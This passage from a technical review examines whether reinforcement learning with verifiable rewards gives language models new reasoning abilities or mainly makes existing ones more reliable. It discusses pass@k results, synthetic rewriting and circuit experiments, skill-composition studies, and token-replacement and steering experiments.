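In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator as Pass@K but counts a sample as correct only if its answer is right and its reasoning is accurate and complete. An 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

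The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024 on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is better evidence because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. If the judge is reliable, training led the model to produce sound solutions to some problems where the base model had produced almost none.

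The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 and on a set of easier competition problems, where the base model soon produced sound solutions too. On Minerva, the trained model did no better than the base model. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes physics problems and free-form answers. The main weakness of the evidence is the judge, which requires complete reasoning and so may penalize a base model for skipping steps it could have written out. RLVR may partly teach a model to present its work in full.

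Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem about why rewarding right answers should improve reasoning. If sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer, GRPO gives sound attempts a positive advantage on average and unsound ones a negative advantage. Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time, while unsound reasoning does so 10 percent of the time. Then 26 percent of the attempts are right. In a large group, the average advantage is (0.90 − 0.26)/0.439 = +1.46 for sound attempts and (0.10 − 0.26)/0.439 = −0.36 for unsound ones.

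That condition is plausible, but Wen and colleagues accept that it can fail when a model has learned a bad shortcut that happens to work. The theorem also concerns the average effect of training on problems the model sometimes gets right, so it doesn't settle whether the model becomes able to solve harder ones. In practice the effect was slow. In their DAPO run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning.

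### Longer training

The early training runs may have been too short and too narrow. ProRL, a project at Nvidia, trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on more kinds of task. To keep the model exploring, its developers periodically reset the reference copy that GRPO penalizes the model for diverging from, among other measures. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reported new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged a loss on pass@k.

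Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested two ProRL models again with far more attempts. Four of ProRL's developers took part in this study. For each problem the researchers recorded whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither solved it at least once. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per problem for most of the mathematics comparisons and up to 16,384 for logic puzzles. Some of their results were:

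| Trained model | Solved by both | Solved only after training | Solved only before training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Chance alone moves some problems between the middle columns. A model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one test and not in the next. But if training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why ProRL v2 lost 175 problems and gained only 48.

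Of those 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 points, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts, which supports the claim of some expansion. On other tasks, the apparent expansion disappeared as the number of attempts grew. On another graph-colouring task, the model answered correctly 12 percent of the time before training and 96 percent after, yet both versions reached 100 percent within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, the model scored 4 percent before training and 28 percent after when given one attempt, but 40 percent before and 30 percent after when given 1,024.

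ProRL also started from a model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The comparison therefore shows what further reinforcement learning adds to that model, but gives little evidence of how far the trained model differs from a true base model.

### Why training loses problems

The losses may come less from reinforcement learning itself than from training too much on problems the model can already solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model solves a problem in 1 of 8 training attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100 percent, since 1 − (7/8)^256 is almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can make the model solve it more reliably, but it can't noticeably raise pass@256. It also concentrates the model on the solutions it already prefers, which can make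 it worse at other problems.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs. Most of the drop in pass@256 came after pass@1 had nearly stopped improving. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

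The final model solved 38 of the 265 test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that RLVR extends what a model can solve, but their own check for sampling noise weakens that evidence considerably. If a model's success rate hasn't changed and it gets one correct answer across two rounds of 256 attempts, that answer will fall in the second round half the time. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance becomes an unlikely explanation once a problem with no correct answers in the first round has at least five in the second. Only 3 of the 38 problems had that many. The final model also failed to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times.

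Chen and colleagues got a more persuasive result by updating the model only on problems that it had just failed eight times out of eight. Its pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Under standard GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, but their version gave each wrong answer a fixed penalty. The penalty makes the failed attempts less likely and leaves more probability for other answers, including solutions the model rarely tries. The base model could probably already solve many of those problems given enough attempts, since a model that would almost certainly solve a problem in 256 attempts can still easily fail eight times in a row.

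Their full method gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves and skips those it solves at least half the time. It kept most of the gain in pass@1 and matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests. The difference in pass@256 was under half a point on three tests and 10 points, or 3 problems out of 30, on the 2025 AIME. These are single runs of one 7-billion-parameter model, but they suggest that developers can avoid most of the loss in pass@256, even if large gains are harder to get.

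Other results from 2026 depend on the starting model and the test. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only after training when it always picked the most likely token. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5 percent. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through its pretraining and found gains in both pass@1 and pass@32, though many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found came after more than 32 attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of the process, that training can either expand or shrink the range of problems a language model solves in a fixed number of attempts, depending on the conditions.

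### Whether training can add what a base model never writes

Some also argue that no experiment is needed, because RLVR has nothing to reward if a model never writes a correct answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof of this by Davis and Recht, and concludes that such training can only improve how the model chooses among outputs the base model already produces.

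The argument holds for a model whose probability of success is exactly zero. But as Wu and colleagues note, a language model's final step gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text has one too. Sampling software often excludes the least likely tokens, but which tokens it excludes changes as training changes the weights. The limit is therefore practical. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts probably has a success rate below 0.3 percent, but no number of failures can show that the rate is zero.

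The same fact weakens the claim that a solution was "already in the base model", because in the strict sense every solution to every problem was. A solution that appears once in a billion attempts is unavailable to users in practice, so training that makes it appear once in ten attempts gives them something new.

Training can produce such a jump without rewarding that solution early on. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that the chance of completing a long chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate to 90 percent per step, the model will complete all 20 steps in about 12 percent of attempts, or one in eight, without having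 learned any new kind of step. Training can then reward the long solution directly.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a similar process in a large training run. The model has a trillion weights, about 35 billion of them active for any one token, and its training included no written reasoning from other models. For each problem, the developers sampled 128 attempts and kept the problem only if between 10 and 80 percent of them succeeded, so at any moment the model was learning only from problems it could already sometimes solve. That set changed as the model improved, and after thousands of training steps the model scored 97.0 percent on the 2025 AIME. The score is evidence of reliability, but measuring how much training expanded the range of problems the model can solve would require giving the base model thousands of attempts at the same problems.

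Most direct comparisons involve models of 1 to 32 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Yue and colleagues said in their conference talk that a preliminary test on Mistral's Magistral Medium, a much stronger reasoning model, agreed with their conclusion, but their slides give no figures. *LUMOS* (2026) compares models of 7, 13 and 32 billion weights and suggests that RLVR builds real ability in the smaller ones and mainly makes sampling more efficient in the largest. Its evidence is that RLVR's lead over training on written solutions narrows at 32 billion weights, which could happen for other reasons.

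### Reliability and reach

Lost reach matters most to people who can recognize a right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests, or a mathematician with a proof checker, can run a model a thousand times and keep whatever passes. For them, a base model or one trained more briefly may be the better tool on hard problems. Someone who asks a question once and can't check the reply gains little from a model that answers it correctly once in 1,024 attempts. For that person, an improvement like the one from 12 to 96 percent in graph colouring matters far more.

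The evidence so far suggests that RLVR's largest and most consistent effect is on reliability, with real but mostly small gains in reach. This counts against the idea that the training usually gives a model new methods. It is weaker evidence about deliberate reasoning, because a model could become more reliable either by carrying out known steps without mistakes and noticing when one has failed, or by following one good template every time. Pass@k can't distinguish between these explanations because it records only whether an answer was right.

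## Training experiments in which the model's earlier data are known

When a trained model solves a problem by a method that its base model almost never used, it is hard to say whether the method is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, attribute this to the pretraining text, which is usually too large and opaque for anyone to tell which skills the base model learned from it. Researchers therefore build small artificial worlds and generate every example themselves. Some train a tiny model from scratch, so they know all of its training data. Others teach invented facts or rules to an ordinary model, which takes fewer resources, but the model still uses general methods it learned in pretraining, such as ways of linking one step to the next.

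### A world of letter strings

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. Each rule lets the model replace a short string with a single letter, or expand the letter back into the string. Suppose three of the rules turn dff into b, ae into c and bc into a. The word dffae then reduces to a in several ways:

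| Route | Steps |
|---|---|
| One rule at a time | dffae → bae → bc → a |
| With a macro step, which does two successive reductions at once | dffae → bae → a |
| With a parallel step, which does two independent reductions at once | dffae → bc → a |

During pretraining, the model saw only single-rule steps, never macro or parallel ones, in random chains that mixed expansions with reductions and had no goal. The researchers then used GRPO to train it to reduce long words to a target letter. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its lines joined up and it ended on the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The program did not check whether each rewrite followed the rules, so an attempt could earn the reward with an invalid rewrite, such as bae to c.

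The model had 256 tokens per attempt. At level 1, a solution that applies one rule per step fits within that limit. At level 2 it is one step too long, and each level after that, up to level 5, adds another step, so the model needs shortcuts from level 2 on. The researchers trained the model on levels 1 to 3 and tested it on all five.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5 percent of 80 test problems: 10 of 16 at level 1, 3 at level 2, 1 at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. The paper labels all 80 problems as over the budget, but by its own definition the level 1 problems fit within it. The pretrained model therefore solved only 4 of the 64 problems that require a shortcut. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems even at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

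Yue and colleagues mostly did not find this kind of gain in pass@k at high k in ordinary models. However, part of the gain comes from the token limit. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time, so the experiment is better evidence of a new, shorter method than of a new class of solvable problems.

Because Abdulsalam and colleagues had written the rules, they could classify every rewrite in every output. Early in training, successful attempts consisted mostly of single-rule steps. Macro steps began to increase at around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps came later. The model found new macro steps fastest at around iteration 10,000, and by the end of training, most of the macro steps it used had appeared at earlier checkpoints. The model had therefore built up a stock of shortcuts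 that it reused, which would not happen if it were only finding them by chance.

A macro step leaves out a line of working. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare this to chunking, in which expert chess players learn to treat several pieces as a single unit. The result is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a method that was not in the model's earlier data, but it is little evidence about whether the training makes a model check its work.

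### Why invalid shortcuts became rare

The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method that samples several attempts at each problem and trains the model to imitate only the successful ones. Both methods used the same problems, the same reward and four attempts per problem. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest levels.

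Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid, so the number of shortcuts tried does not explain why GRPO did better. The difference probably comes from how each method handles failed attempts. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two right answers, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If an invalid rewrite appears in one success and four failures, the success contributes +1.73 and the failures −2.31, so the total is −0.58 and the rewrite becomes less likely. A valid macro step that appears in both successes and one failure gets a total of about +2.9 and becomes more likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the two successes, so it teaches the model to copy the invalid rewrite along with everything else in them.

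In general, if n of G attempts succeed, and a pattern appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the net push is

√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The sign depends only on whether the pattern is more common among successes or among failures at the same problem. This limits the worry that GRPO rewards anything that accompanies a right answer, because a phrase equally common in right and wrong answers gets no net push. But an invalid rewrite that reliably led to the right letter would still become more common. The formula leaves out clipping, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and differences in length, so it gives only the direction of the push.

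Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would push the model in the same direction as ordinary reinforcement learning. But in practice each group of samples is small, and the model repeatedly copies whatever happened to be in a few successful attempts.

### What the pretraining had to contain

The researchers also varied how strongly the pretraining chains favoured reductions over expansions. When a word allows three expansions and one reduction, a reduction weight of 1 gives the reduction a probability of 1/4, and a weight of 4 raises it to 4/7. With low weights, macro and parallel steps never became established during reinforcement learning. With higher weights, they appeared earlier and in larger numbers.

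A higher weight produces more reductions overall, and also more reductions in a row. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a set of chains with about as many reductions as the chains with weight 2, but more scattered. A model pretrained on these behaved much like one pretrained with weight 1, so the model apparently needed to see reductions in a row. This is probably because a macro step is such a run with the middle left out. The pretraining text included full runs, although it never included the shortcut itself.

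### Shortcuts in logic circuits

In the letter world, a macro step such as bae to a is a fixed string that the model could memorise. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar test in which Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, had to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logic gates with meaningless tokens and changed the variable names in every problem. They first trained the model on written examples that taught it what each gate did and how to remove one gate at a time. They then used GRPO to reward only correct final answers, with a limit of 128 tokens.

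Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but few of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro step, and none relied on an invalid one.

The table shows which macro steps the model learned. The first stage of training had demonstrated none of them. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

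| Macro step | Needed during GRPO | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Since the variable names differed each time, the model must have learned something more general than particular strings. It also applied the same idea to a third simplification that training never required, dropping a part of the circuit that always has the same value. It never used the fourth, which works on a different principle, so the transfer was real but narrow. Qwen3-4B's pretraining text also surely included Boolean algebra, and the model may have drawn on that knowledge once it had worked out what the disguised gates did.

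### Combining skills that a model has learned separately

Most studies in this area address the more general question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps it can already carry out individually. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model individual functions on strings, withheld the combinations, and found that it learned to combine the functions during reinforcement learning. Later studies found this only under certain conditions.

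Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on invented biographies. The model had to memorise some facts and read others in the prompt, and combined questions required both kinds. For example, to give the occupation of the business partner of Global View's chief editor, the model might read in the prompt who the editor is and then recall who the partner is.

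The researchers trained one model directly on written solutions to combined questions. It answered 90 percent correctly if it had seen the same chain of relations in training, but only 18 percent if the chain included a relation that had appeared in no training question. Reinforcement learning then barely improved its accuracy. A second model, trained on the two skills separately, began at 35 percent on the first kind of question and 24 percent on the second, and improved greatly after reinforcement learning on combined questions. It then beat the first model on unfamiliar relations at every split of the data the researchers tried. Models that lacked one of the two skills generalised much less well.

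Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new combined skills only after a model has mastered the separate ones. But their model also answered a quarter to a third of the combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning began, so GRPO had plenty of correct combinations to reward from the start.

*Primitives and Paths* shows how much this matters. It taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit (dropping any carry). Test problems required two to four operations in a row, with at least one of each kind. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over three runs of GRPO, were:

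| Training before GRPO | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations, no combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Only the first operation, 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |

The model in the first row performed each operation perfectly on its own but learned nothing from GRPO, because it never produced a complete solution to reward. The model in the last row failed every test of the second operation alone, yet it improved because the combined examples had given it a few complete solutions. Mastering the separate skills was therefore not enough for a model to improve, and in this task it was not strictly necessary.

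GRPO may need very few initial successes to improve a model. A Gemma model with the same training as the model in the first row also solved none of the test problems before GRPO, but afterwards it solved 48 percent on a single attempt. According to the training records, before GRPO it could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

This may explain a disagreement between two other studies. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B arithmetic in an 11-number system with scrambled labels. After seeing problems with two linked parts, the model learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Without any linked examples it did not improve, although it could solve each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. But the same training would succeed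 with a starting model that occasionally combines its skills and fail with one that never does.

### Practising the steps alone

The experiments just described used combined problems for reinforcement learning. A developer might prefer to train on single steps, which are easier to write and check, and hope that longer solutions follow.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* makes the strongest case that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before. It used four invented systems of calculation. One was modelled on the rotors of a cipher machine, and in it combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B (counting from A as 0 and starting again after Z). Qwen, Llama and Gemma models were trained with GRPO only on single operations, then tested on problems that needed two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training,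 22.6 percent became solvable at least one time in eight, and the average success rate on those was about 60 percent.

The paper's explanation is that gains on single steps multiply over a chain. The models' accuracy on whole problems did correlate with the product of their accuracies on the steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. But the Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

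*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit. The tasks involved data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-step problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might add two more steps, deleting the first number and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single-step problems and another on combined problems, for the same number of training steps.

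Training on single steps often improved performance on those steps but did not reliably help with combined problems, while training on combined problems helped with both. The gap between the two kinds of training was modest when a problem repeated one operation, larger when it mixed insertions with deletions, and largest when the model had to work through several branches and merge the results. The copy trained on single steps was nearly perfect at the steps themselves, but its accuracy on the branching problems soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew. Two other models showed the same gap on problems with mixed operations.

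Part of the advantage may come from extra practice, since each combined problem contains several operations. He and colleagues also give a mathematical reason, proving that the chance of failing a combined problem is at most C × e. Here e is the error rate on single steps, and C is larger when single-step practice gives poorer coverage of the situations that arise in combined problems. C is at least the number of steps, so with 20 steps and an error rate of 2 percent, the bound is at least 40 percent. Poor coverage raises the bound further. For example, one situation might make up 1 percent of the practice problems but arise once in every combined problem. A model that handles it correctly only half the time, and makes no other mistakes, has an error rate of 0.5 percent in practice but fails half the combined problems.

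The two results are compatible if the models started at different points. Raising per-step accuracy from 30 to 70 percent makes a correct five-step solution about 70 times as likely, but raising it from 95 to 98 percent makes one only 1.17 times as likely. A model that is already good at the steps has little to gain from practicing them more, but it still lacks experience of passing results from one step to the next. Problems that repeat one kind of operation also require less of this experience than problems that switch between several.

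Other studies mostly support He and colleagues. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved separate mathematical skills but seldom helped with problems that required combining two of them. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a third of the basic skills were missing from the reinforcement learning data. Adding them back one at a time did little to improve performance on longer combinations, but adding examples that combined them restored much of the lost performance.

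### When the training composes and when it amplifies

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve, using 100-million-parameter models they had pretrained from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems it used, so it made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

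On longer problems, the outcome depended on how hard the training problems were. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less well. This may explain the results of Yue and colleagues, who tested models on school and competition mathematics, which pretraining text covers heavily.

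Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help a model combine steps when the task is somewhat harder than those it solves reliably, it can already do most of the steps, and a few of its attempts succeed. If the model already produces complete solutions often, training mainly makes them more frequent. If none of its attempts succeed, the model learns nothing until someone adds worked examples or easier problems.

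Amplification can still improve a model substantially. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model to solve their arithmetic problems in two ways, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result, and let it use either at random. Working forwards suits problems that ask for a result, and working backwards suits those that ask for an unknown starting number. After reinforcement learning, the model chose the suitable method for each problem, and its accuracy on longer problems rose from 47 to 96 percent. The accuracy of a model that had learned only to work forwards rose from 57 to 58 percent. Choosing a method to fit the problem is plausibly part of deliberate reasoning, and the model learned to do this using only methods it had already been taught.

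### Which solutions a model learns first

Some combinations are harder to learn than others of the same size. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues also used. The puzzles had three or four numbers, and the researchers sorted solutions by structure. In (A + B) × (C − D), there is one operation on each side of the multiplication sign. In A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), both other operations come after the first division sign.

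The models learned balanced structures first and were slowest to learn those with the hard part at the end. For solutions with four numbers and division as the main operation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 88 percent of its balanced attempts, 77 percent of those with the hard part first and 61 percent of those with the hard part last. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 91, 83 and 80 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that the last kind is difficult because the model must write "A ÷" before it has worked out what follows. A model could avoid this by working out the bracket first in its chain of thought, so the remaining gap suggests that these models did not consistently do this.

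The models also solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on. Within 32 attempts, the smallest model solved 68 percent of puzzles with five numbers and 41 percent of those with six. In another run, the researchers removed every puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training data, and the model still learned to use the pattern. Before training, it could write expressions of that form but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. Nobody knows how many such puzzles were in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, so this result can't show that the skill was new, and Park and colleagues don't claim it does.

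Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs, showed a similar preference. Among proofs that split into two parts, the second part contained most of the work in 35 percent of those in the model's earlier training data, compared with 29 percent of those it wrote after reinforcement learning. The comparison is indirect because the version from just before reinforcement learning was not available to test.

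### From small worlds to large models

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) combined real mathematics problems in *Composition-RL*, which provides the closest link between the small experiments and ordinary training. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. In the combined version, this sum is X, Y is X − 6, and Y replaces a number in the second problem, so the model has to solve the first problem to get the second one right.

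This made easy problems useful again. During ordinary training on the MATH problems, Qwen3-4B soon solved about three quarters of them on every attempt, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such problems. Training on the same number of combined problems instead raised its average on four mathematics tests from 16.6 to 18.8 percent. The average rose from 25.7 to 30.4 percent for a 14-billion-weight model, and from 15.5 to 30.1 percent for a 30-billion-weight model. The last gain is probably exaggerated, because the largest model scored well below the 14-billion-weight one after ordinary training, which suggests that its ordinary training run went badly. Combined problems are also harder, so the improvement may come as much from difficulty as from practice at combining.

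He and colleagues found the same one-way transfer in a small test of tool use, where a model trained on requests needing one function call did poorly on requests needing several. The dependence on pretraining also appears outside the letter world. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion weights from scratch and could predict the models' performance after reinforcement learning from how well the models had predicted moves in pretraining. Longer pretraining also led to faster improvement and higher final scores in a mathematics model with 1 billion weights.

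These results make it likely that the same mechanisms operate in large models, but they don't show how often. In the small experiments, researchers know the basic steps and can test each one, but a real proof or program can be divided into steps in many ways. A large model's pretraining text also already contains a great many combinations of steps. Finally, the small experiments mostly reward completing a chain of steps, so they are much more informative about how a model acquires a method than about whether it notices and corrects its own mistakes.

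## Experiments that replace tokens or edit the reasoning text

Small training experiments show how a model can acquire a method, but not whether the lines it then writes affect its answer. To find out, researchers change the text while a model is writing it. Replacing some of a base model's tokens with a trained model's shows which choices produce the gain from training. Altering or removing a reasoning model's text shows whether its answer depends on what it wrote.

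### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised its average accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then combined the two models into a hybrid that writes each token as follows:

1. Both models read the text so far, and each computes its most likely next token.
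2. If the two tokens differ, the hybrid writes the trained model's token.
3. If they are the same, the hybrid samples a token from the base model in the usual way.

The hybrid used the trained model's token at about 4 percent of positions and reached 18.4 percent accuracy, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training. On MATH-500, hybrids of three different model pairs recovered between 87 and 107 percent of the gain.

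The high recovery is less surprising given that the base model usually writes the most likely token when the two models agree on it, which keeps the hybrid's text close to what the trained model would have written. The low rate of disagreement between the models is more informative. Even so, 4 percent of an average response of 6,217 tokens is about 250 tokens, and each one changes the text that the base model continues from. The hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

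Another possible explanation of the gain is that training only makes the base model's most likely responses more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested this with power sampling, which needs no training and aims to draw each response with a probability proportional to the fourth power of its original probability. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500 this raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 13 for reinforcement learning, and on the AIME it brought no consistent gain. But power sampling only approximates the distribution it aims for, and it worked poorly on long responses. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 percent. The small gains could therefore be due to the sampler's flaws, which makes the test weak evidence against the explanation.

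### "Alright" and "Wait"

Every response from the hybrid began with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening. Zhang and colleagues tried giving the base model that word and no further help, along with some variations:

| What the base model received | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then its own likeliest token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% | 36.7% |
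| The trained model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| For comparison, the trained model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |

A single word recovered 35 percent of the gain, which fits the earlier finding that a better prompt can account for much of an apparent improvement in reasoning. The figure is rough because adding the next word of the trained model's opening cut the recovery to 17 percent, and the base model's score varied between 8.2 and 10.3 percent across repeated runs.

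The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points, more than half of the gain. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether words of reflection explained this gain by inserting them according to fixed rules, without using the trained model. One rule forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it started a new section heading straight after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. Another inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. Accuracy under that rule was 6.3 percent, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

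"Wait" seems to help only in the right place. In one successful response, the hybrid added 404 and 405 to get 809, then took a "Wait" from the trained model and checked for double counting. In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, Zhang and colleagues found that opening and pause words made up only about 2 percent of the replacements, while three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. The experiment doesn't show which replacements mattered, and many probably had no effect.

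Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. Their results fit this idea but don't establish it, because the rules they tried were crude. A learned rule for when to insert "Wait" might have recovered more.

The hybrid may also avoid some of the loss that Yue and colleagues found in the range of problems trained models can solve over many attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4 percent of the AIME problems, about the same as the base model, while the hybrid solved 67.5 percent. Having two models to draw on does not explain this difference, because Zhang and colleagues solved only 61.5 percent when they used the trained model for 92 percent of attempts and the base model for the rest. The hybrid's lead over the base model could still be due to chance, and it needs more compute because both models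 run for every token. But the result suggests that a model can keep most of the accuracy gain without losing as much variety.

### When to reason and how

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) let the base model choose the words but changed its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They used nine pairs of base and reasoning models.

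1. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's output into between 5 and 15 kinds, using a small network that groups sentences by the activations they produce. Checking a result is one example of such a kind.
2. For each kind of sentence they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, pushes the base model towards writing that kind of sentence.
3. They let the base model solve problems. Wherever its next token differed from the reasoning model's, they used the reasoning model's activations to select which vector to add.

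This steering recovered an average of 76 percent of the accuracy gap for four models trained only by reinforcement learning, but very little for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 percent for the distilled models, although the results in their table average about 8.5 percent unless QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

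The fairest comparison is between three models that share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Their results on MATH-500 were:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

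Control experiments confirmed that both the vectors and their timing matter. Choosing the kind of sentence at random cut the recovery to between 20 and 28 percent, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

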